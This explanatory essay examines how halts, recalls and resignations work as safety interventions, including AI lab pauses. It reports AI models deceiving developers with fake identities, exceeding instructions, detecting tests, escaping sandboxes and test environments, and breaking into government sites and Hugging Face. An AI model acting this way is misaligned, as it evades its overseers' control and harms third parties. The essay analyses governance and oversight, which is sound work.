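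Google DeepMind made a looser reservation in the 2025 text of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, since strong security at one company does much less good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from another. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

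California's SB 53 is the law closest to the bond in the payoff table. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But Anthropic deals with such laws in separate documents, and OpenAI covers its legal duties in the *Frontier Governance Framework* and puts the practices that go further in the *Preparedness Framework*, so the fines probably don't apply to the companies' most ambitious promises. A fine of $1 million would also be a very small bond for a company worth close to $1 trillion.

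### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped work several times in the late summer of 2026. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited another reason for the pause, early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. So the August pause roughly followed the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during a Critical model's development.

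In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had, among other things, entered government websites without permission. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), so the end of the halt depended on OpenAI's own confidence.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. The *Preparedness Framework*'s thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. Astra failed because of how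 it behaved, so OpenAI was applying an internal standard that outsiders knew much less about than about the framework.

#### Cost and aftermath

OpenAI decided to shelve Astra 6.1 a day before its annual developer conference. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The investors' reaction is a reason to doubt the cynical theory that OpenAI shelved the model for publicity.

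The loss was fairly small, though. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it gave up one release but kept most of the value of its spending on training. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so customers waited only a month or so longer than planned for a better model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same month, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

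A company can much more easily keep a standard that makes it give up one product than one that could make it lose its place in the race. The decision also stood, and OpenAI's management could do the same with the next model. But we can learn little from the episode about what OpenAI would do if a safety test required a year-long halt.

#### What outsiders could check

Anyone could see that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out, and there was some indirect evidence that the problem was real. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, that model had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models and had created fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described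 as real.

GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so the same report implies that either GPT-6.1 was considerably worse or OpenAI had raised its standard after releasing GPT-6. Jain's public explanations described the failures but didn't give the scores or the pass mark, which would show which was true. Jackson thought OpenAI had probably made the right decision, but objected to a private company making it and to the public having to take the company's word that the next version would be safer.

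On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company called full safety cases, like those in aviation, a long-term aim. These safety documents would be most useful if they included the test results for models that failed. An outside evaluator with GPT-6.1's scores could run the same tests on GPT-6.2 and report whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered the pass mark.

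## Timing, scope and explanation of a halt or recall

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fairly easily because no customer had ever used it. Most halts come later and are harder, because people have bought the product and built habits or businesses around it. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a regulator can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

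### When leverage peaks

Suppose a new flame retardant for sofas harms children, and a regulator suspects it. Each year more homes contain the sofas, so a ban can prevent less of the harm. But new studies also come out, so a ban becomes more likely to survive a court challenge. The last column of this table, which uses made-up numbers, multiplies the harm a ban can still prevent by the chance that the ban survives.

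| Year | Harm a ban could still prevent | Chance that the ban survives | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| 4 | 20% | 85% | 17% |
| 5 | 10% | 95% | 10% |

The regulator has the most leverage in year 0 but the best evidence in year 5. The best time for it to act is year 2, when it would still lose in court half the time. If it waits until it is 95% sure of winning, it prevents about as little harm as if it had acted on a hunch at the start.

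The table leaves out chemicals that turn out to be harmless, for which an early ban only does damage. A temporary halt does less damage in these cases because the regulator can lift it once the studies come back. The regulator can also limit sales while it waits, so that the second column falls more slowly. Collingridge preferred measures like these, which keep a decision easy to correct.

The biologists who deferred their DNA experiments in 1974 acted early, when few laboratories could do the work and nobody had shown any harm. In other cases leverage disappears in a day. Once an AI company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), for example, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

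### The Tylenol recall of 1982

Johnson & Johnson did not face this dilemma in 1982, because the evidence arrived all at once. On 29 September, people in the Chicago area began dying after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, a leading painkiller. Someone had put potassium cyanide in the capsules. At least seven died, and prosecutors have never charged anyone with the murders.

The company expanded its recall in steps. On 30 September it recalled one batch of about 93,000 bottles and warned doctors and hospitals. It added a second batch the next day. On 5 October, after capsules containing strychnine turned up in California, it recalled every bottle of capsules in the country, about 31 million, at a cost of about $100 million. The chief executive, James Burke, later said that the FBI had advised against the national recall because it might encourage imitators.

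The company stopped advertising Tylenol, told people not to take the capsules, and offered to exchange them for tablets, which are much harder to poison. It told reporters at first that it kept no cyanide at its plants, but quickly admitted the mistake when it learned that one of its laboratories used some for testing.

Tylenol's share of the American market for non-prescription painkillers fell from about 35% before the deaths to about 8% just afterwards. Capsules went back on sale within about two months, in a box with glued flaps and a bottle with a plastic band around the cap and a foil seal underneath. A year after the deaths, Tylenol's share was back to about 30%.

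This was a durable intervention, but several things made it easier than most. A stranger had poisoned the capsules, so the public could see the company as another victim. A laboratory could find cyanide in a capsule within hours. Tamper-resistant packaging was cheap, and any shopper could check it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) soon required it from every manufacturer, so Johnson & Johnson's competitors had to pay for seals too. The company also sold the obvious substitute, and the recall cost about 2% of its annual sales.

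Tylenol's reputation before the deaths probably also helped. Encaprin, an aspirin capsule that Procter & Gamble launched nationally in 1984, was the target of a cyanide hoax in 1986, and its sales never recovered. That same year, another woman died from a poisoned Tylenol capsule, in New York State. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling all over-the-counter capsules, so it could still act after the first recall.

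### Flavoured e-cigarettes and the products left out

The FDA also regulates tobacco, and it gained authority over e-cigarettes in August 2016. A year later, it gave manufacturers until 2022 to submit their existing products for review. *E-cigarette Unit Sales, by Product and Flavor Type* (Ali, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) reports that sales in American shops rose from 5.6 million units every four weeks in November 2016 to 22.0 million in August 2019. Juul, a San Francisco company whose device takes prefilled cartridges called pods, had about 75% of sales by the end of 2018.

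In November 2018, Juul stopped selling its fruit, mango, creme and cucumber pods in shops. Teenagers seem to have moved to mint and menthol, and the share of high-school students who vaped rose from 20.8% to 27.5% in a year (Lincoln Daily News' *Juul Labs to stop sales of mint-flavored nicotine pods in U.S.*). In September 2019, the Trump administration announced a plan to clear the market of mint, menthol and every other flavour except tobacco (AAFP's *JUUL Suspends U.S. Sales of Non-tobacco, Non-menthol Flavors*).

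Juul stopped selling fruit and dessert flavours online in October 2019. In November it stopped selling mint pods, which made up about 70% of its pod sales, according to CSP Daily News. Its chief executive said the company had to "earn the trust of society", but it was also struggling to survive a national backlash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Juul stops selling mint-flavored vape pods in U.S., keeps menthol* (2019). Fear of regulators was probably at least as strong a motive as safety.

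The FDA's final policy of January 2020 was much narrower than the September plan. From 6 February, the agency would prioritise enforcement against flavoured cartridges, except menthol ones. It would act against disposable e-cigarettes and refillable tanks mainly if their makers marketed them to minors or did too little to prevent minors from getting them. The FDA expected the policy to have little effect on vape shops that mostly sold products without cartridges, according to a passage quoted by Consultant360.

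When Juul stopped selling mint pods, Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids predicted that children would move to Juul's menthol pods and to other companies' mint products (KFF Health News). Menthol rose from 11% of cartridge sales in August 2019 to 62% in May 2020. But the larger change was to disposable e-cigarettes, which came in fruit flavours and needed no pods.

#### The change in products and the change in total use

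The best figures come from the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which students fill in at school. *E-cigarette Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Wang, Neff and colleagues, 2020) gives the figures for 2019 and 2020, and *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) gives those for 2025. The 2019 number in the last row is calculated from the percentages above it.

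| | 2019 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-school students who vaped in the past 30 days | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| High-school students who did | 27.5% | 19.6% | 7.1% |
| Number of high-school students who did | 4.11 million | 3.02 million | 1.13 million |
| Share of them who mainly used disposables | 2.4% | 26.5% | 70.7% |
| Number who mainly used disposables | about 100,000 | 790,000 | 780,000 |

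Between 2019 and 2020, the number of high-school students who mainly used disposables rose by about 700,000, while the number who vaped at all fell by nearly 1.1 million. Anyone who quotes only one of these figures will conclude that the restrictions failed or that they worked, depending on which one they choose. By 2025, disposables had more than two-thirds of the high-school market, but about as many students used them as in 2020, after a rise and fall in between.

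Sales followed a similar pattern. Ali and colleagues' totals and shares imply that four-week cartridge sales fell by about 6 million units between August 2019 and May 2020, while disposable sales rose by about 1.1 million. Disposables therefore replaced less than a fifth of the lost cartridge sales. These figures include sales to adults and omit online and vape-shop sales, about half of the total, so the true fraction may have been higher.

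The restrictions don't explain much of the fall in total use, though. Sales had been falling since August 2019, and the 2020 survey started three weeks before enforcement did. *Characteristics of e-Cigarette Use Behaviors Among US Youth, 2020* lists other possible causes, including a new minimum age of 21, education campaigns and alarm over an outbreak of lung injuries linked to vaping.

A better test is whether young people who used the restricted products quit more often than those who didn't. *Youth Use of e-Cigarette Flavor and Device Combinations and Brands* (Kasza, Hammond and colleagues, 2023) followed the same young people from 2019 to 2021. Among those who had vaped sweet flavours from cartridges, 51.5% were still vaping two years later, compared with 47.6% of those who had used other known products. The sweet-cartridge users therefore quit slightly less often, the opposite of what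 the FDA wanted, but the difference could easily be chance. Of those who kept vaping, 84% had switched to a product the 2020 policy hadn't prioritised.

Vaping among 14- to 17-year-olds still halved over those two years, from 12% to 6%. Kasza and colleagues also point out that young people's use of Juul fell in England and Canada, which had no restrictions on particular devices. The disposables market had started growing in spring 2019, so the FDA's policy wasn't the only cause of the shift between products.

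#### What the FDA could still do

In July 2020 the FDA told the makers of Puff Bar, a popular disposable e-cigarette, and several other brands to take their flavoured products off the market. Puff Bar disappeared for a while, then came back with synthetic nicotine, which the FDA's tobacco powers didn't cover because it wasn't made from tobacco (*Impact of the Food and Drug Administration enforcement policy on flavored e-cigarettes*). Congress closed that gap in 2022. By 2025 the most popular brand among students who vaped was Geek Bar, from a company in Shenzhen, and 64% of them had used it in the past month. Nearly 90% of students who vaped used flavours other than tobacco.

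The FDA loosened its position in 2026. In May it authorised four e-cigarettes made by Glas, including the first fruit-flavoured ones it had ever authorised. In a later memo, the agency acknowledged that the fruit flavours were not significantly better than tobacco flavour at helping smokers quit, according to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026). The agency also issued guidelines that let companies launch some nicotine products before it has fully reviewed them. Some officials who enforce the rules learned of the guidelines the night before their release, according to Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026).

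In August an appeals court overturned the FDA's refusal to authorise more than 1.2 million flavoured vaping products. It held that the agency had unlawfully applied a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban" (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*, published on a site sympathetic to vaping).

Far fewer young people vape than in 2019, so the FDA's restrictions on e-cigarettes didn't backfire, but the agency lost leverage over the market. In 2019 the dominant company was Juul, an American firm that gave up most of its pod sales partly to satisfy regulators. By 2025 the leading brands came mostly from Shenzhen, and their makers had much less to fear from the FDA. An intervener that can pressure a single dominant company should try to settle the rules for the whole market before that company shrinks.

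Some young people have also moved to nicotine pouches, which are placed in the mouth. Glantz (2026), in *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA's permissive policy*, reports that the share of students using them rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 1.7% in 2025. That increase is small compared with the fall in vaping, but the next shift between products may be harder to detect, because only 36% of the schools selected for the 2025 survey took part and the government has abolished the office at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) whose staff had led the 2020 report.

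### The vaccine pauses of 2021

A drug regulator can halt a vaccine overnight, but when the vaccine returns, people will take it only if they believe the regulator. In spring 2021, regulators in Europe and the United States halted Covid vaccines because of rare blood clots, and many experts feared the halts would do lasting damage to public confidence.

By 10 March, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had counted 30 clotting events among about 5 million people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine. By 16 March, 17 EU countries had suspended its use, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Spain's health minister said her country was acting "in the interest of caution". On 18 March, the EMA declared that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Most countries resumed using it after about a week, but Denmark and Norway never did.

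The American pause began on 13 April, when the CDC and the FDA recommended it "out of an abundance of caution" (quoted that day in AARP's *U.S. Pauses J&J Vaccinations to Probe 'Extremely Rare' Blood Clots*). They were reviewing six cases of a rare and severe clot, combined with low blood platelets, after more than 6.8 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine (Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*). An advisory committee met the next day and again on 23 April, when it voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults. The FDA added a warning about clots, mainly for women under 50. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about that risk.

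#### What ten days cost and bought

*Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 confirmed clotting cases by 21 April, all in women, three of whom had died. It also describes a model in which 9.8 million more people received the vaccine over six months, at half the earlier rate. The model predicted about 26 clotting cases and 586 to 1,435 fewer deaths from Covid.

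At the old rate, about 1.1 million people would have had the vaccine during the ten-day pause. If none of them had ever been vaccinated against Covid, there would have been very roughly 65 to 160 extra deaths from the disease by the same model, against about three clotting cases avoided. Most people could wait or switch to another vaccine, so the actual number of extra deaths was much lower. But it is hard to justify the pause by the clots it prevented in those ten days.

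The better justification is that doctors learned not to treat this syndrome with heparin, which they often use for clots. The CDC sent them guidance on the first day. The committee also learned that women aged 30 to 39 were most at risk, with 11.8 cases per million doses, compared with 0.9 for women over 50.

*Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* argues that the harm a pause does depends heavily on the alternatives. The United States had two other vaccines when it paused Johnson & Johnson's, whereas Australia had built its programme largely on AstraZeneca's. Even in the United States, many local health programmes had been using Johnson & Johnson's single dose for homeless and housebound people, who were hard to reach a second time.

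#### Effects on confidence

The share of adults willing to take the paused American vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by 19 April. Federal health officials began to favour the other vaccines at the end of 2021, after further reports of clots, and it never regained an important role.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, concluded that the pause had a small net effect on vaccination as a whole. They surveyed people before, during and after it. Among the unvaccinated, the proportion who wanted to delay or refuse vaccination was already rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause. It rose by 0.4 points a day during the pause and then levelled off.

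The hesitancy measure covers only unvaccinated people, so it tends to rise as willing people get vaccinated and leave the group. A rough correction is to multiply it by the share of all respondents who were still unvaccinated, which puts hesitant people at about 42% of everyone surveyed before the pause, 43% during it and 40% afterwards. These figures make it even harder to conclude that the pause did much damage.

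But a small average effect can hide large effects in opposite directions. Among unvaccinated people who trusted the CDC, 44% said the pause made them more willing to take one of the other vaccines, and 22% said it made them less willing. Among those who distrusted the CDC, 13% said they were more willing and 64% said they were less willing. The survey described the clots to respondents before asking about this, so their answers may overstate how much the news changed anyone's mind.

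The European evidence is similar. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused and later resumed use of the vaccine with nine that carried on. After the pause, the share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower in the countries that paused, a difference well within chance (p = 0.86). But these figures imply a margin of error of about six points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop. People in the other nine countries also saw the news from their neighbours, which would make the two groups look more alike.

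Surveys taken closer to the event disagree about the short-term effect. In Luxembourg and nearby areas, Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022) reported in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* that willingness to be vaccinated was falling sharply before the EMA's statement, and that the vaccine's return restored much of it. In the Netherlands, de Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022) reported in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public’s vaccination intentions* no significant changes between surveys taken just before and just after the suspension. In Italy, Deiana and colleagues, cited in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, found that people moved from AstraZeneca's vaccine to Pfizer's.

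Together, the studies suggest that a short pause with a public review does little harm to a regulator's credibility, at least where most people can get another vaccine. They provide much less evidence about long or repeated pauses.

The EMA's reassurance may have been riskier than the suspensions. In March it stated that vaccinated people had no more clotting events than the general population. That comparison counted all clots, so it could easily miss the real danger, a rare combination of clots and low platelets. In April, 12 of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study restricted the vaccine for younger people.

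### What to settle before announcing a halt

An intervener should be able to answer four questions in writing before it tells anyone outside:

1. **What evidence can it show on the first day?** A count needs a denominator, such as six cases in 6.8 million doses, so that people can judge the size of the risk. If the best evidence is confidential, like the memo that OpenAI's board held back, someone the public trusts should see it beforehand and be ready to vouch for it. If the evidence is still thin, a short halt is easier to defend than a permanent one.
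2. **What will people use instead?** The list should include products that hardly anyone uses yet, since disposables had only about a tenth of e-cigarette sales when their rise began. The halt should cover every substitute that is at least as dangerous, or the intervener should offer a safer one. It should also name somebody to track sales of the others each month, and work out who has no substitute at all.
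3. **What should users do today?** They need to know what has stopped, whether to throw the product away, and what symptoms or faults to look for. The announcement should separate what the intervener knows from what it suspects, and leave out any reassurance that next week's data could overturn.
4. **When will it review the halt, and on what terms?** The terms should name the people who decide and the findings that would end the halt, narrow it or make it permanent. They should also cover the likeliest result, which is that the evidence is still unclear on the day.

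For an invented electric heater, the announcement might read:

> We have stopped selling the K2 heater. If you own one, please unplug it now. Four of the 60,000 we have sold have caught fire, and we don't yet know why. We will lend you an older model, which has a different switch and has had no fires. An independent laboratory is testing the K2 and will publish its results on 14 March. We will sell the K2 again only if the laboratory finds the cause and confirms that we have fixed it. If it needs more time, the K2 will stay off sale and we will announce a new date.

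The company should keep the words "we don't yet know why", though its lawyers will probably want to delete them. If it guesses at the cause on the first day, it may have to retract the guess in March, when it needs people to believe that the heater is safe.

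## Choosing between objecting, resigning and staying

Most people who notice a danger can't order a halt or a recall. An engineer or an adviser can object, resign, or keep working and hope to do some good. The standard account of this choice is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches shops or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change the organisation by complaining, arguing or organising. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving, which gives them longer to use their voice.

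### Why threatening to leave can work better than leaving

Suppose a researcher objects to a product launch. Losing her would cost her employer V, delaying the launch would cost C, and the employer estimates the chance that she will leave if ignored as q. The employer should delay if q × V is greater than C. If V is $2 million and C is $1 million, it should delay if it thinks she is more likely than not to leave.

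If she could never leave, q would be zero and she could only try to persuade. But once she has left, the employer has lost the $2 million and can't recover it by delaying the launch. Her resignation still matters if colleagues might follow or the public reacts. Hirschman pointed out that in a boycott, customers keep some leverage after they leave because they promise to come back when the firm changes. Employees can seldom make that promise, since someone else soon has their job.

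V also rises faster than the number of people leaving. If any two of ten engineers can keep a system running, the company can survive eight resignations but not nine. Real teams have less abrupt thresholds, but this effect is partly why 747 signatures could reverse the OpenAI board's decision, while one resignation usually changes very little.

Leaving can also weaken the objections of the people who stay. Hirschman got this idea from Nigeria's railways, which were losing traffic to lorries in the 1960s but hardly improved. The most demanding customers, who would have complained the loudest, switched first. The railways could manage without these customers' money because the state covered the losses.

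Something similar can happen to a safety team. Suppose ten people each give a different rating, from 1 to 10, for how worried they are about the company, and anyone more than 3 points above the team's average feels isolated and leaves. The average is 5.5, so the two most worried people leave. That lowers the average to 4.5, so the person at 8 leaves too. The remaining seven average 4, and the company now finds its safety team much easier to satisfy even though nobody has changed their mind.

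People can't escape some harms by resigning. A physicist who leaves a bomb laboratory still lives in a world with bombs. Hirschman thought this was a good reason to stay and fight, but he also saw that it could easily become an excuse, because the worse an organisation gets, the more its doubters can feel needed. He drew on James Thomson, a former official who had described how colleagues with doubts about the Vietnam War became tame dissenters. President Johnson reportedly greeted one of them with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". An objection that everyone expects is easy to hear politely and then ignore.

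### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. From 1947 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence began pressing for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb.

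Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October, and all eight advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. They still wanted more fissile material and more small atomic bombs for the battlefield, so they weren't objecting as pacifists. Nobody had a workable hydrogen bomb design yet. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that the United States should never build such a bomb, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil "in any light" and proposed asking other countries to pledge not to develop it.

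The AEC's commissioners agreed with the committee by three votes to two, but on 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. The committee's report was secret, so the public could not weigh its arguments. Oppenheimer considered resigning. By his later account, he heard that the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, didn't want him to resign or argue in public, and he stayed.

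In early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked, and Oppenheimer stopped resisting the hydrogen bomb. But he and his committee still opposed a second weapons laboratory, which Teller wanted because he thought Los Alamos was working too slowly. Teller found allies in Congress and the Air Force, and the AEC opened the laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Los Alamos exploded the first hydrogen device two months later, and Livermore's first devices failed to produce the expected yield in 1953.

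Oppenheimer's committee term ended in 1952, and he became an occasional consultant. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. Lewis Strauss, by then the AEC's chairman, let him choose between giving up his consulting contract and answering charges, and he chose to answer them. After a closed hearing in spring 1954, a panel found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his security clearance. The AEC upheld the panel's decision on clearance by four to one on 29 June, a day before his contract would have expired.

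#### Advice, conduct and enemies

Oppenheimer's advice alone can't explain his downfall, because seven other people gave the same advice and kept their clearances. Rabi, who had called the bomb evil, even succeeded him as chairman.

Oppenheimer's conduct alone can't explain it either. He had been close to many Communists before the war. In 1943 he also lied to security officers about an approach from a friend, Haakon Chevalier, who had mentioned a way of passing information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer had refused, but he invented details to protect Chevalier. The AEC had most of this on file in 1947, when its commissioners, including Strauss, let him keep his clearance.

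By 1953 Oppenheimer's enemies had power over him. He had ridiculed Lewis Strauss before a congressional committee in 1949, in a dispute about exporting isotopes, and had annoyed Air Force generals by questioning their reliance on huge bombs. Joseph McCarthy's campaign against suspected Communists was also under way. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. In 2022 the Department of Energy annulled the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance because the process had been so flawed.

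But his enemies also needed the other two factors, his advice and his conduct. His advice gave them much of their motive, and it probably mattered more than the other seven's because people listened to him more. His lie gave them grounds they could defend, since the AEC's majority based its decision on his character and associations and said it wasn't punishing his opinions. Of the three factors, his conduct was the one he could most easily have changed. An adviser who expects to say unwelcome things to powerful people should be scrupulously honest with the security office.

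Oppenheimer had also lost most of his influence before the hearing. Rabi told the panel that if the government didn't want Oppenheimer's advice, it could stop asking for it. Truman would probably have approved the hydrogen bomb whatever the committee wrote in 1949, so whether its advice backfired depends mostly on Livermore. The committee's resistance helped Teller argue for Livermore as a rival laboratory, and for decades the United States had two teams competing to design weapons. It's hard to tell how much danger that added.

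### Rotblat's quiet exit

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared a German bomb. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up on building one and asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviets. He agreed not to tell his colleagues his real reason for leaving, and let them think he was worried about his wife in Poland.

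Rotblat resigned without protest, and his departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb about seven months later. Hardly anyone would remember his resignation if not for what he did after 1950.

Rotblat moved into medical physics at a London hospital, where he needed no security clearance. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout. Rotblat concluded from Japanese measurements that the bomb got much of its energy from splitting uranium, which made it far dirtier than the public knew, and he published his findings. In 1955 he signed Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto against nuclear war. Two years later he helped bring 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to a meeting in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences gave Soviet and Western scientists a private channel during the test-ban negotiations, and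 Rotblat and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Oppenheimer had far more influence than Rotblat in 1949, but it depended on a clearance that the government could withdraw. Rotblat's later influence came from other scientists' trust and from calculations that anyone could check. But it took him about a decade to build, and history books omit people who left other dangerous projects just as quietly and then achieved nothing.

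### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Many of OpenAI's safety staff left in the year after the board failed to remove Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August.

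Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, suspected that most of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He told Fortune (2024) that researchers who wanted to publish on AGI's risks faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. His doubts predated the board crisis, but the removal of three safety-minded directors strengthened them. So the failed dismissal probably also led some of the staff who agreed with the board's worries to leave OpenAI.

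Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported on these agreements, the company released former employees from them. Everyone after him therefore had less to lose by leaving and speaking out.

The departures did less to slow the race. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own AI company. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led the Preparedness team's work on catastrophic risks, to another role. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later stepped down. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). This leaves nobody whose main job is to object, though the arrangement might still be sensible.

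### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly within a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, published a two-page letter with footnotes, warning that "the world is in peril". Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked the letter's vagueness.

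In a blunt post on 8 September, Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. Two days later, Forlini (2026) put the post's views at more than 150 million. Fortune counted at least four earlier resignations or joint statements over safety at the leading labs since 2023, so novelty can't explain the response.

Coxon was 27 and worked on making AI more capable. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic only in May 2026, according to Huxiu's *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees. He probably had very little influence over either company's decisions. Three other things helped him:

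- He gave up money. He left two months before any of his equity vested, and told Axios (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".
- Senior colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, agreed with him about the danger, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).
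- The timing was good. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, admits that he didn't think much of the resignation at first, and says it became a national story in the wake of the breach.

Amodei called for a slowdown within about a week of Coxon's post, and other chief executives agreed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention that began with the post and grew with those statements. The post probably helped prompt the statements, but the chief executives were also reacting to months of incidents.

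Forlini complained that Coxon had left the public frightened without saying what anyone should do. Three days after Coxon's post, his former colleague Joe Benton offered some answers. Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he asks for stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, minimum standards for safety frameworks and independent checks on whether companies meet them. He doubts that politicians will slow AI down while nobody outside the companies can see what the best models do. Far fewer people noticed his post than Coxon's, although it was much more useful to anyone drafting a law.

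### OpenAI's dismissals in October

On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three published a letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered the next day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) gives these dates.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it dismissed had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say publicly what information it meant, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

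In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they followed the working norms of the time. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said his managers told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to monitors, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

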